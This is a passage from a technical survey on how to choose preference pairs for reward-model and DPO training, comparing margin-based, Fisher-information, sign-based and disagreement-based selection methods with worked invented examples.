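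But the replacement probabilities were unrelated to the true rewards, so even a pair with a very large true gap could get an almost random label. When a pair is actually close, the probability matches the small gap, so the label is weak evidence but not misleading. The simulation is therefore a good argument for removing corrupted labels, but it provides little evidence about uncorrupted labels on close pairs.

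### A test on both reward models and policies

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, because they trained both a reward model and a DPO policy on every dataset they built. They took the prompts from UltraFeedback and collected responses from 30 open-weight models. An ensemble of small networks predicted the reward of each response, and they used the spread of its predictions to measure uncertainty. A selection method then picked two responses per prompt for a large language model to judge, and they updated the ensemble with the new labels.

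The final reward models and policies all started from the same model with 8 billion parameters, and the table shows how much they improved on it. That model scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2 and averaged 0.506 on the four policy benchmarks, which cover maths, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.02 between reward models and 0.008 between policies as significant.

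| Method | Responses it pairs | Reward model | DPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four random responses, and one of the other three | +0.287 | +0.036 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst of all, according to the judge | +0.318 | +0.111 |
| DeltaQwen | Always those of a 32-billion and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model | +0.100 | +0.137 |
| InfoMax | The two with the most uncertain comparison | +0.297 | +0.016 |
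| DTS | Two that are each plausibly the best | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| MaxMinLCB | A reliably strong response and its toughest rival | +0.230 | +0.016 |
| DRTS | One plausibly the best, one plausibly the worst | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | The two with the largest plausible gap | +0.339 | +0.120 |

MaxMin, DRTS and DeltaUCB all select for a large gap among the available responses, and all three beat random selection on both tests. Compared with random selection, DeltaUCB more than doubled the policy's improvement, from 0.046 to 0.120, but raised the reward model's improvement by only about a fifth, from 0.278 to 0.339. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better policies than 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on a complete dataset collected without active selection.

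DeltaQwen shows that a large gap between responses is not enough to train a good reward model. Its pairs produced the best policy but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, since every comparison is between the same two models. A reward model can do well on such data by learning to recognise the larger model's style, which helps little on RewardBench 2.

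InfoMax comes closest to a pure toss-up rule, though none of the methods is one. It picks pairs with the widest range of plausible win probabilities, and for a given uncertainty about the rewards, that range is widest around even odds. Its reward model was 0.019 better than the one from random selection, just short of the threshold, but its policy was clearly worse. DTS and MaxMinLCB often pair two strong responses, and they did worse than random selection on both tests. DeltaUCB adds the uncertainty of both responses to their predicted gap, so it isn't a pure largest-gap rule either. The added uncertainty may be why it produced the best reward model.

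Two features of the experiment limit how well the results apply to human labels and existing datasets. The judge was a language model that rated each response separately and preferred the one with the higher average rating, so its errors on close pairs may differ from those of people comparing two texts. The methods also chose among many responses to each prompt, so they kept every prompt. In a dataset with one pair per prompt, keeping only pairs with large gaps removes prompts, and perhaps whole topics. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the test with prompts from Skywork, whose pairs had been curated for reward modelling, the original pairs trained a better reward model than the selected ones.

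### Using a current and an outside gap together

The two rules contradict each other less if they apply to different models. An ideal pair might have a large outside gap, so that its label is reliable, and a small current gap, so that there is something left to learn. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, cite earlier successes with each half of this combination and propose subtracting one from the other:

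alignment potential = |outside gap| − |current gap|.

For the invented pairs, this gives 1.8 for A and 0 for both B and C. It is the first measure so far to put A clearly ahead of the other two, but only because the outside model detects the wrong step and both gaps happen to be on the same scale.

Huang and colleagues developed the measure for policies, which have no score layer. In DPO, the score of a response is β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π is the probability that the policy gives the response and π_ref is the probability from a fixed reference model, usually the one training started from. The constant β sets the scale of the score, and so how much the current gaps count relative to the outside gaps. The measure ranks pairs by largest outside gap when β is close to zero, because the current gaps vanish, and by smallest current gap when β is very large, because the outside gaps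 no longer matter.

The absolute values in the formula guard against wrong labels. In one example, the outside model preferred an incorrect answer by 6.2 points, while the policy preferred the correct one by 5.5. A signed difference would be 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and would mark the pair as extremely valuable. With absolute values, the result is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. GPT-4 also agreed with the labels more often on pairs selected with absolute values than without them.

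The drawback of this protection is that the score would also have been 0.7 if the outside model had been right and the policy badly wrong, even though the policy could learn a great deal from such a pair. Huang and colleagues still found that policies based on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B did better when trained on the 40% of pairs with the highest alignment potential than on a random 40% or on the same number selected by either gap alone. They did not test this selection method on reward models.

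Deng and colleagues combine the two kinds of gap in a different way. They first train a small model with DPO on a random part of the data and use its signed gaps, along with those of an outside reward model, to check the labels. Each gap m becomes a probability that the label is right:

P = (m − L) / (U − L), with m cut off at a lower limit L and an upper limit U.

For two sources with probabilities P₁ and P₂, the combined value is P₁P₂ / (P₁P₂ + (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)). If both are 0.9, the result is 0.99. If one is 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is 0.5. If one is 0, the result is 0 unless the other is 1, in which case the formula is undefined. The sources often disagree. In UltraFeedback, the small model's gaps correlated only weakly with the outside model's, although small models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters gave similar gaps. Two outside models with similar RewardBench results could also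 differ on whether a pair was clear.

Deng and colleagues selected 10% of UltraFeedback this way. Llama, Mistral and Qwen policies trained on that subset scored 3 to 8 percentage points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than policies trained on the whole dataset. AlpacaEval 2 uses a judge model to compare a policy's answers with those of a reference model.

The two methods disagree about pair B. Both of its gaps are 2, so Deng and colleagues' method ranks it above A, but its alignment potential is zero. This may be because the methods use the second gap for different purposes. Deng and colleagues use the small model's gap to check the label, so agreement raises the pair's rank. Alignment potential uses the current gap to measure what the policy has already learned, so a large gap lowers the pair's score. Both methods have worked, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from removing bad labels,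 since that is what they have in common.

### Dividing the gap by the distance

*DCRM*, which stands for distance-calibrated reward margin, combines the gap and the distance in one formula:

DCRM = (σ(r) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1).

Here r is the reward an outside model gives the chosen response minus the reward it gives the rejected one. The edit distance e is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other. The last term, p, is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities that the policy's starting model gives the two responses. The ratio is meant to show how much of the contrast is worth learning, with the numerator representing the useful difference and the denominator the total difference.

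With plausible invented distances, the three pairs score as follows.

| Pair | Outside gap r | Edit distance e | Log-probability difference p | DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one wrong step | 2 | 6 | 3 | 0.038 |
| B: refusal against compliance | 2 | 300 | 99 | 0.00095 |
| C: style only | 0 | 200 | 19 | 0 |

A and B have the same outside gap, but A scores forty times as high. C scores zero however far apart its responses are. DCRM ranks A first, as alignment potential does, but for a different reason. DCRM doesn't estimate what the policy already gets right, so a thousand pairs like A would all keep their high scores even after the policy had learned to spot the error.

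The formula doesn't divide the edit distance by the length of the responses. Two long responses can differ by more tokens than two short ones, so the formula probably favours short responses. In the paper's datasets, the average edit distance was 370 to 542 tokens and usually made up most of the denominator.

*DCRM* tests the measure by comparing DPO policies trained on datasets with different average DCRM. The correlation between a dataset's average DCRM and the resulting gain on AlpacaEval was 0.59. The correlations for the individual components were 0.43 for the reward gap, −0.51 for the edit distance and −0.55 for the log-probability difference, so the combination is only slightly more predictive than the log-probability difference alone. The datasets also differed in which models had written the responses. Datasets written by the policy's own starting model had the highest DCRM and mostly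 produced the best policies, but training on a model's own responses may help for reasons unrelated to DCRM.

A second test avoids part of this problem by keeping the pool of responses fixed. The usual method takes five responses to a prompt and pairs the highest-reward response with the lowest-reward one. Best-of-N² pairing considers every possible pair and picks the one with the highest DCRM. The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates in percent. Before training, they were 12.57 for Llama 2 7B and 14.15 for Llama 3.2 1B.

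| Source of the responses | Llama 2, usual pairs | Llama 2, DCRM pairs | Llama 3.2, usual pairs | Llama 3.2, DCRM pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's starting model | 22.36 | 22.41 | 22.80 | 24.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.49 | 17.42 | 19.43 | 21.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B | 14.13 | 16.82 | 20.01 | 24.53 |

The last row overstates the benefit, because the usual pairs there use only one response from each model, while DCRM could choose among several. In the first two rows, the gain is about two points, except for Llama 2 on its own responses, where it is negligible.

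In an ablation with Llama 2 on its own responses, the reward gap was the most important part of the formula. Selecting pairs by small distance alone, without the gap, lowered the win rate from 22.41 to 14.81. Dropping the log-probability difference lowered it only to 22.10. Dropping the edit distance raised it to 24.04 but lowered the scores on two other chat benchmarks. So small differences are useful only when they come with a large gap. All of these results are for DPO policies. We don't yet know whether DCRM would select good pairs for a reward model, and the results for DeltaQwen are a reason not to assume it would.

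### Asking annotators how strong the preference is

Every gap so far is a model's estimate. Annotators can also report how clear a comparison is, which a binary label doesn't record. On pair A they might call the correct solution "much better", and on C they would contradict one another. This information comes only after labeling, so it can't help decide which pairs to label, but it can change how much each label counts in training.

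For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five annotators compared each pair and rated one response slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3) than the other. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar ratings. They dropped the 10% of pairs where even these three ratings were far apart, and another 22% whose average rounded to zero. Agreement, measured with a version of Cohen's kappa that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Part of that increase is automatic, because they removed the ratings and pairs on which annotators disagreed. Still, the remaining 7,118 pairs are fairly clear comparisons, with most of the close ones removed.

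They then trained reward models based on Llama 3.1 70B with three losses, where m is the strength, from 1 to 3. Some models started from the plain language model and others from a reward model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The last two columns give percent accuracy on RewardBench.

| Loss | Formula | From the language model | From the ratings model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −log σ(gap) | 91.5 | 92.7 |
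| Margin | −log σ(gap − m) | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | −m · log σ(gap) | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss worked best in both cases. It has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the data. The margin loss instead subtracts m from the gap, although the gap's units have no natural relation to the annotators' scale. Suppose pair B has a strength of 3 and a gap of 2. The standard loss leaves a prediction error of 0.12. With the margin loss, the error becomes 1 − σ(2 − 3) = 0.73, so the pair still has a large effect on training even though the model already ranks it correctly. That may be why the strength ratings helped less in the margin loss.

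For models trained from the language model, scaling raised accuracy from 80.3 to 83.5 on difficult chat comparisons and from 90.5 to 93.2 on safety, but lowered it from 97.9 to 96.0 on reasoning. Wang and colleagues also trained DPO policies with the three losses. The policies' AlpacaEval scores were 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0, with standard errors of about 1.7, so they do not clearly differ.

Asking annotators for a rating takes extra effort, but software can record their response times automatically. People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. But some annotators are faster than others, and long texts take longer to read, so a response time means little by itself. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within groups, such as the comparisons made by one annotator, and uses only the order of the times, not their exact values.

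Suppose an annotator decided quickly on one pair and slowly on another, and let s₁ and s₂ be the reward model's gaps on them. The method adds a fixed zero at the end of the ranking and trains the model to make this order likely:

P = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1).

The second factor, σ(s₂), is the Bradley-Terry probability, and it is the only factor when a group has one comparison. The first factor trains the model to have a larger gap on the quicker decision than on the slower one. Suppose the current gaps are 0.2 on A and 2 on B. If the annotator was quicker on B, the observed order has a probability of 0.42. If the annotator was quicker on A, the probability is 0.11, and training will widen the gap on A relative to B.

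In simulations with artificial response times, the method matched standard training while using 61% to 83% of the data. Real response times from MultiPref, a dataset of text comparisons with four annotations per pair, did not help. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that these times were too noisy. They included the time annotators spent rating the strength of their preference and giving reasons for it.

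Other measures of strength did better in the same test of reward models. Ranking pairs by stated strength, slight or clear, raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414). Ranking them by how many of the four annotators agreed raised it by 3.0 points and matched standard training with about 30% fewer pairs. However, this method needs more labels in total. In place of ten pairs with one vote each, a team would need seven pairs with four votes each, or 28 votes, so the method is useful mainly where several people have already labelled each pair.

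## Combining difference and uncertainty with Fisher information

Distance and label entropy each miss something the other measures. Pairs B and C have the same distance, but the model can largely predict B's label and cannot predict C's. A and C have almost the same entropy, but the responses in C are ten times as far apart. Fisher information, a standard tool for planning experiments, combines difference and uncertainty. It also includes the direction in which the responses differ, so it can score a batch of pairs together.

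### What one label adds

The derivation starts from the training step. With a linear score, let d be the features of the first response minus those of the second, and let p = σ(w · d) be the model's probability that the first one wins. Let a be 1 if the annotator prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the label is a · log p + (1 − a) · log(1 − p), and its gradient with respect to the weights is (a − p) d. Sourati, Akcakaya and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Objectives based on Fisher Information in Active Learning*, define Fisher information as the covariance of this gradient. Three facts then give the formula:

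- Before labelling, a has mean p, so the gradient averages zero.
- The variance of a is p(1 − p), as for any yes-or-no outcome.
- The feature difference d does not depend on the label, so it leaves the covariance as the outer product d dᵀ, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is dᵢ times dⱼ.

The Fisher information of one comparison is therefore

I = p(1 − p) d dᵀ.

The information in a dataset is the sum of these matrices over its pairs. With many labels, the inverse of this sum approximates the covariance of the estimated weights. A hundred labels on pair B provide 42 units of information about the weight on substance, which gives a standard error of 1/√42, or 0.15. A hundred labels on pair A provide 0.99 units and a standard error of 1.0, as large as the weight.

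The table shows the two factors for the invented pairs.

| Pair | Squared distance | p(1 − p) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one wrong step | 0.04 | 0.248 | 0.0099 |
| B: refusal against compliance | 4 | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| C: style only | 4 | 0.250 | 1.00 |

Distance matters because a label can only help to choose between weights that predict different probabilities for it. If the weight on substance were 2 instead of 1, the probability of the chosen response would rise from 0.55 to 0.60 on A and from 0.88 to 0.98 on B. A single label on A therefore does little to distinguish the two weights.

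The factor p(1 − p) matters because a nearly certain label will almost always come back as expected, even if the weights are slightly wrong. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare a pair with such a label to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, whose result reveals little about either player. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes choosing pairs as a trade-off between exploring where the model is uncertain and exploiting pairs that give strong gradients.

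In practice, the product of the two factors can easily rank pairs mostly by distance. Distance is squared, so a tenfold difference in distance becomes a hundredfold difference in information, while p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.25 and falls slowly until the model is quite confident.

### From one pair to a batch

Comparing batches requires turning the summed matrix into a single number. The most common choice is D-optimal design, which maximises the determinant. The weights that remain plausible after labelling form an ellipsoid around the estimate. Its volume is proportional to 1 divided by the square root of the determinant, so a larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights.

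A single pair provides information in only one direction, so with two or more features the determinant of its Fisher information matrix is zero. Adding a prior avoids this. The prior used below is the identity matrix, which means each weight has a standard deviation of 1 before any pairs are seen.

| Labelled pairs | Information on substance | Information on style | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
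| None | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| A | 1.01 | 1 | 1.01 |
| B | 1.42 | 1 | 1.42 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| B twice | 1.84 | 1 | 1.84 |
| B and C | 1.42 | 2 | 2.84 |
| C twice | 1 | 3 | 3.00 |

Repeats add less than new directions. The first label on B multiplies the determinant by 1.42 and the second by only 1.30, but a label on C after the first B still doubles it. In general, if M is the information collected so far, including the prior, a new pair multiplies the determinant by

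1 + p(1 − p) dᵀM⁻¹d.

The term dᵀM⁻¹d is the current variance of the pair's reward gap, which shrinks as labels on similar pairs come in.

The discount doesn't rule out repeats. Choosing C twice gives 3.00, slightly more than choosing B and C, so a method that adds one pair at a time chooses C twice before it chooses B. If the model's probabilities stay the same, a long run of labels is divided almost evenly between B and C. Pair A gets none, because B measures the same weight and provides 42 times as much information about it.

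The ranking of single pairs is more troubling. The determinant puts C, the style-only pair, first and A, the pair with the decisive error, last, whereas alignment potential and DCRM both put A first. The determinant differs because it increases with any reduction in uncertainty about the weights, even weights unrelated to quality. A hundred labels on C would establish that the weight on style is zero to within about 0.1, which could keep the model from accidentally learning to prefer one style. But a team that wants its reward model to detect wrong steps would have spent its labeling budget on learning about style.

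As training proceeds, another label on A can become more informative than another label on B. This happens once the weight on substance is a little above 3, when the model gives the refusal in B a probability of about 0.998. A label on C is still far more informative than either.

Sourati and colleagues also assume that annotators' answers follow the model's probability rule with the true weights. If hurried annotators don't notice the wrong step in A and choose at random, the formula still assigns their labels as much information as those of careful annotators.

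Other designs summarise the matrix differently. A-optimal design minimises the sum of the variances of the weights. E-optimal design concentrates on the direction with the least information from the data, as *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) explains. G-optimal design minimises the largest variance among the predicted gaps. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses this criterion for comparison queries.

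Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that D- and G-optimal design lead to the same optimum in the simpler version without p(1 − p), when the design specifies what share of the labels each pair receives. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that the largest value of dᵀM⁻¹d at that optimum equals the number of features. The invented model has two features, and putting half the labels on B and half on C gives a value of 2 for each. Shen, Sun and Ton prefer D-optimality because it doesn't require inverting the matrix, as A-optimality does, or choosing in advance which comparisons to predict, as G-optimality does.

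### Selecting pairs for a neural reward model

The formula applies to a linear score with fixed features, but training a neural reward model also changes the features. Shen, Sun and Ton handle this by treating the last layer as a linear model and updating the features between rounds.

1. Train a reward model on the labels available so far.
2. Run every candidate pair through it, and record the difference d between the two responses' features just before the score layer, along with the predicted probability p̂.
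3. Use p̂ in place of the unknown true probability to compute p̂(1 − p̂) d dᵀ for each candidate. A "past-aware" version also adds up the information from pairs that already have labels.
4. Choose the batch with the largest determinant.
5. Have annotators label the batch, retrain the whole network, and start again.

Step 4 can't be solved by brute force, because the number of ways to choose 500 pairs from 20,000 has more than a thousand digits. Shen, Sun and Ton instead start with every candidate in the batch at a weight of 1, calculate how quickly the determinant would fall if each weight were reduced, and keep the pairs with the steepest slopes. The slope is proportional to p̂(1 − p̂) dᵀM⁻¹d, where M is now the information in the entire pool, so the same matrix is used for every candidate.

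This shortcut compares each pair with the pool but ignores the overlap between the pairs it selects. Suppose the pool contains ten copies of B and ten of C, and we can label only ten pairs. The relative slopes are 0.081 for B and 0.091 for C, so the shortcut selects all ten copies of C, which gives a determinant of 11. The best batch has six copies of C and four of B, which gives a determinant of 18.8.

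One way around this, mentioned by Shen, Sun and Ton, is to draw pairs at random with probabilities proportional to their slopes. Here that would select about five of each and give a determinant of about 18.6. The other way is to add one pair at a time and update M after each, which finds the best batch in this example but not in every case. Sourati and colleagues note that selecting a batch is NP-hard for a related criterion, so no known method always finds the best one quickly. The logarithm of the determinant has diminishing returns, meaning that a pair never adds more to a larger batch than to a smaller one inside it, and they note that this property guarantees a good result from adding one pair at a time.

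The method is less reliable where it depends on the model's predicted probabilities. If the model is 99% sure of the wrong answer on a pair, p̂(1 − p̂) is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller than for a toss-up at the same distance. Selection will tend to skip that pair, although its label would correct the model more than almost any other. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* leaves the probabilities out of the matrix, which avoids this problem, but its method then cannot give less weight to comparisons whose outcome is obvious.

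The features may also be wrong. Liu and colleagues caution that nobody has fully studied how good these local approximations are for deep reward models, and Shen, Sun and Ton say that their method depends on informative features. If the model represents a correct and an incorrect program almost identically, squaring the small distance between them gives the pair a score near zero. The method then never selects such pairs for labeling, so the model doesn't get the labels that could teach it the difference.

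### A comparison of eight rules

Shen, Sun and Ton tested both versions of the determinant in a comparison of eight selection rules. Four of the rules are easy to apply to the invented pairs.

| Rule | What it maximises | Ranking of the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | Determinant of the Fisher information | C, B, A |
| Entropy | Label entropy, as in the toss-up rule | C, A, B |
| Maximum difference | The current model's reward gap | B, A, C |
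| Design matrix | The determinant without p(1 − p) | B and C tied, then A |

The past-aware determinant ranks pairs the same way as the D-optimal rule until some are labeled, and then its ranking depends on which pairs have labels. Coreset is a rule for finding a small set of pairs that would train nearly the same model as the full pool. BatchBALD selects pairs whose labels are expected to give the most information about a model's uncertain parameters.

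Shen, Sun and Ton first looked at how the rules behave on an artificial reward with two peaks on a plane. The maximum-difference rule mostly compared extreme points with many others. The entropy rule compared points with similar rewards. The D-optimal rule chose varied points and often compared several of them with the same one, which served as an anchor.

The main test used prompts from HH-RLHF, with its helpfulness and harmlessness parts treated as separate datasets. The 40,000 training prompts each had ten responses, which came from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each round used 500 prompts, which allow 22,500 comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Each rule selected between 125 and 1,000 pairs from a random 20,000 of these. Existing open-source reward models labeled the pairs in place of people. The reward model being trained was a small network with three hidden layers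 on top of fixed text embeddings, so retraining it on 10,000 labels took only minutes.

They tested the trained model on 2,000 prompts with 500 responses each. For each prompt, they measured the rank correlation between its scores and the labelling model's, and the quality of its top-scoring response (best-of-500), as judged by the labelling model. They repeated the experiments with five random seeds.

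Both versions of the determinant did better than the other rules on both datasets and with all three language models, and their results varied less between runs. They also did better across batch sizes and when annotation included comparisons across prompts. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining improved their results, while the other rules showed no clear trend. Doubling the number of candidate prompts or the width of the hidden layers made little difference. Shen, Sun and Ton present these results as curves and do not state how many labels the determinant saved, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

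The D-optimal rule differs from the design-matrix rule only in p(1 − p) and performs better, which suggests that the predicted probabilities help despite their errors. Entropy performs worse than the D-optimal rule, which suggests that the distance matters as well. Together, these comparisons support multiplying the factors.

The test could not expose the weakness that pair C illustrates, because one reward model supplied all the labels and there was no disagreement between annotators. If that model slightly prefers one style, the trained model has to match the preference, so labels on style-only pairs are useful for the test. With human annotators, the same labels might mostly reflect which annotator happened to answer. Since the labelling model also judged the results, a trained model scores well by imitating it, including its faults. The experiment also provides little evidence about reward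 models whose layers are all trained, because the embeddings stayed fixed.

### When only the sign matters

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) object to using D- and G-optimal design at all. These designs reduce uncertainty about the weights or the gaps, but a reward model ranks two responses correctly whenever the estimated gap has the right sign. Suppose the estimated gap is 3 ± 2 on one pair and 0.3 ± 0.5 on another. A method that targets uncertainty would request more labels for the first pair because its interval is wider, even though the whole interval lies above zero and the ranking is already clear. The ranking is still unclear for the second pair, whose interval includes zero.

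Their criterion divides the variance of each gap by the square of the gap itself. If M(λ) is the Fisher information when labels are divided among the pairs in shares λ, the best shares minimise the largest value, over all pairs, of

dᵀM(λ)⁻¹d / (w · d)².

Without the denominator, this would be a form of G-optimal design. The denominator allows a larger variance for clear pairs than for close ones. The true weights w are unknown, so the algorithm approaches the best shares in rounds. It collects a first set of labels using a G-optimal design and estimates the weights. Each later round drops the pairs whose estimated gap is above a threshold, halves the threshold, and recomputes the shares for the pairs that remain. Once every pair has dropped out, the algorithm requests new labels on all the comparisons it selected and fits the final model to those. Relabeling is expensive, but the proof requires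 it because the confidence intervals hold only if the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the answers used in the fit.

Zhao and Jun prove that the final model ranks every pair in the pool correctly with any specified probability below 1. Apart from logarithmic factors, the main term in the number of labels is proportional to the criterion's smallest achievable value. They also prove a lower bound for any method with the same guarantee. If no true gap exceeds G, the criterion's value is at most 1 / (8σ(G)(1 − σ(G))) times the quantity in the lower bound. That factor is 1.2 for G = 2 and 19 for G = 5, so the result is tight only when even the clearest comparisons are fairly uncertain.

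They also propose a simpler greedy rule, which always requests a label on the pair with the largest value of

half-width of the gap's confidence interval − |estimated gap|.

The two intervals above score −1 and 0.2, so the rule picks the second. To show how much this can reduce the number of labels, Zhao and Jun consider d features, each measured by its own pair. One feature has a small weight ε, and the rest have weight 1. A greedy G-optimal method spreads its labels almost evenly, so every pair gets about as many as the hardest one, and the total is on the order of d/ε². The sign-based rule stops labeling a pair once its sign is clear, so it needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, the greedy method needs 10,000 labels and the sign-based rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

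However, the guarantee assumes that no true gap is exactly zero, which excludes pair C. With the identity matrix as the prior and ordinary 95% intervals, the greedy rule gives the invented pairs scores of 0.19 for A, 1.92 for B and 3.92 for C, the same order as with the determinant. Seven labels on B would settle the sign for both A and B, provided the estimate stays near its current value. No number of labels can settle the sign for C, so the rule uses nearly all of the remaining labels on it. D-optimal design would at least keep dividing its labels between B and C. Nearly tied pairs cause a similar but milder problem, because the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the gap.

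### Tests of the sign-based rule

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on human labels from HH-RLHF. They kept Gemma 2 2B frozen as a source of features, trained only a linear scoring layer, and selected pairs in batches of 50. They compared the rule with random selection, uncertainty sampling (the toss-up rule), a streaming method called selective sampling, D-optimal design, and a G-optimal method that picks the pair with the most uncertain gap, averaging the results over 50 random splits of the data.

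The greedy rule was consistently more accurate on held-out pairs than the other five. D-optimal design did well early on but then improved little. Uncertainty sampling started slowly and eventually came close to the greedy rule. Zhao and Jun see this as support for their formula, which combines the confidence width from D-optimal design with the preference for small gaps from uncertainty sampling. They say D-optimal design stagnated because it doesn't use the labels. But the version they describe recalculates p(1 − p) from the current weights, so it uses the labels indirectly. Another possible explanation is that it keeps refining its estimates of gaps whose sign is already clear.

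The second test was best-of-8. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, the trained model chose one, and two larger reward models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, scored the choice. Zhao and Jun report relative improvement. If one method's choices score 1.0 point above a random response and another's score 1.1 points above it, the second has a relative improvement of 10%. The greedy rule beat all five methods at three labelling budgets and with both scoring models. Its lead was largest over selective sampling and smaller over D-optimal design. Some of the confidence intervals include zero, so some individual comparisons don't establish an advantage.

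These results are more relevant to human annotation than those of Shen, Sun and Ton, because the pool contained real disagreements and mistakes. The experimental setup also differs from the theory, which allows a method to query the same pair repeatedly and get a fresh label each time, because every pair in this dataset has one fixed label.

A simulation tested a practical version of the full algorithm that reuses all its labels. The pool had 60 pairs with large gaps in varied directions and 40 pairs with very small gaps that all differed along a single direction. A pair counted as settled when its estimated gap exceeded its estimated uncertainty. At 10,048 and at 20,000 labels, the algorithm settled more pairs than any other method. Uncertainty sampling did by far the worst, because it used its labels on the 40 close pairs, which gave little information about the other directions. The criterion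 for settling a pair closely matches what the algorithm optimises, which favours the algorithm. Still, the failure of uncertainty sampling illustrates why pairs shouldn't be chosen by closeness alone.

### Whether correct signs are enough

Best-of-N only requires the reward model to get the sign of each reward difference right, because a model that ranks every pair of responses to a prompt correctly gives the best response the highest score. Zhao and Jun also argue that ranking all pairs is a better goal than finding the best response, since a model can identify the best of three responses and still rank the other two incorrectly.

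But their guarantee covers only the pairs in the pool. Suppose the true weights are 1 on substance and 0.5 on style, and the reward model has learned 1 and 3. It still gets the sign of the score difference right for every pair that differs in only one of these features. A new response that is one unit worse in substance and one unit better in style than its rival has a true score 0.5 lower, but the reward model scores it 2 points higher. Training a language model against these scores makes such responses more likely, because training favors whatever scores highest. Unlike a method that stops once the signs are right, a design that reduces uncertainty about all the weights offers some protection against this.

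The size of the gaps matters too, as it does in DPO. Developers usually train the language model to maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Liu and colleagues derive the optimal solution, in which each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here r is the response's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model, the better one ends up with σ(gap/β) of their combined probability. Every gap in the interval 3 ± 2 gives the same ranking, but with β = 1 the better response's share could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.99. If the reward model halved every gap, halving β would restore the correct policy, but no single β can correct for gaps that are too large on some prompts and too small on others.

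A compromise between reducing all uncertainty and settling only signs is to reduce uncertainty where it affects the intended use. The Fisher information ratio, which Sourati and colleagues analyse, does this for prediction. It multiplies the inverse of the training information matrix by the information matrix of the test examples and sums the diagonal, so uncertainty counts only in directions in which the test examples differ. If the test consists of pairs like A, a label on B lowers the ratio by 30%, a label on A lowers it by 1%, and a label on C leaves it unchanged, so C drops from first place to last. B still ranks above A because the invented model uses the same feature for refusals and wrong steps. If it used separate features, only labels on A would help. The method requires some knowledge of the test examples, and Sourati and colleagues point out that the test distribution is usually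 unknown beforehand.

In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) apply the same principle to the trained policy. They suggest generating many responses per prompt, which is cheap compared with human labelling, and labelling only the most informative pairs. They derive upper and lower bounds on how far a DPO policy falls short of the best achievable one. Both bounds depend on the choice of pairs through a single information matrix, and the resulting criterion prioritises the directions that affect the policy's final performance. In tests on artificial problems, IMDb film reviews and HH-RLHF, the method needed fewer labels than common selection rules.

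Zhao and Jun's analysis assumes that the class of policies being trained includes the optimal one, and it covers DPO, not a separate reward model. They leave open how a reward model's performance affects the language model trained with it, and they leave a design that targets this effect directly to future work.

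## Estimating information gain from disagreement between models

Fisher information measures how precisely the labels determine a single reward model's weights. A more direct way to estimate uncertainty is to compare the predictions of several reward models that fit the existing labels about equally well. If the models confidently predict different labels for a pair, the annotator's answer will be evidence against some of them. Expected information gain measures, in bits, how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about which model is best.

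### What the measure computes

Let θ be the parameters of the reward model. The posterior is the probability distribution over θ given the labels collected so far. Expected information gain is the mutual information between θ and the next label, which equals the posterior's current entropy minus its average entropy after the label arrives.

For a neural network, this is impractical to compute directly. The posterior covers a huge number of parameters, and every candidate pair would need a new posterior for each of its two possible labels. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid both problems with the fact that mutual information is symmetric, so the entropies of the label give the same answer. If p₁ to p_M are the probabilities that M plausible models give the first response of winning, then

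information gain = H(average of the pₘ) − average of the H(pₘ),

where H is the label entropy. They call the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. The first term is the uncertainty of all the models taken together. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if we knew which model was right. The difference comes from not knowing which one is right.

The table applies the formula to the invented pairs, with two equally plausible models.

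| Pair | The two predictions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
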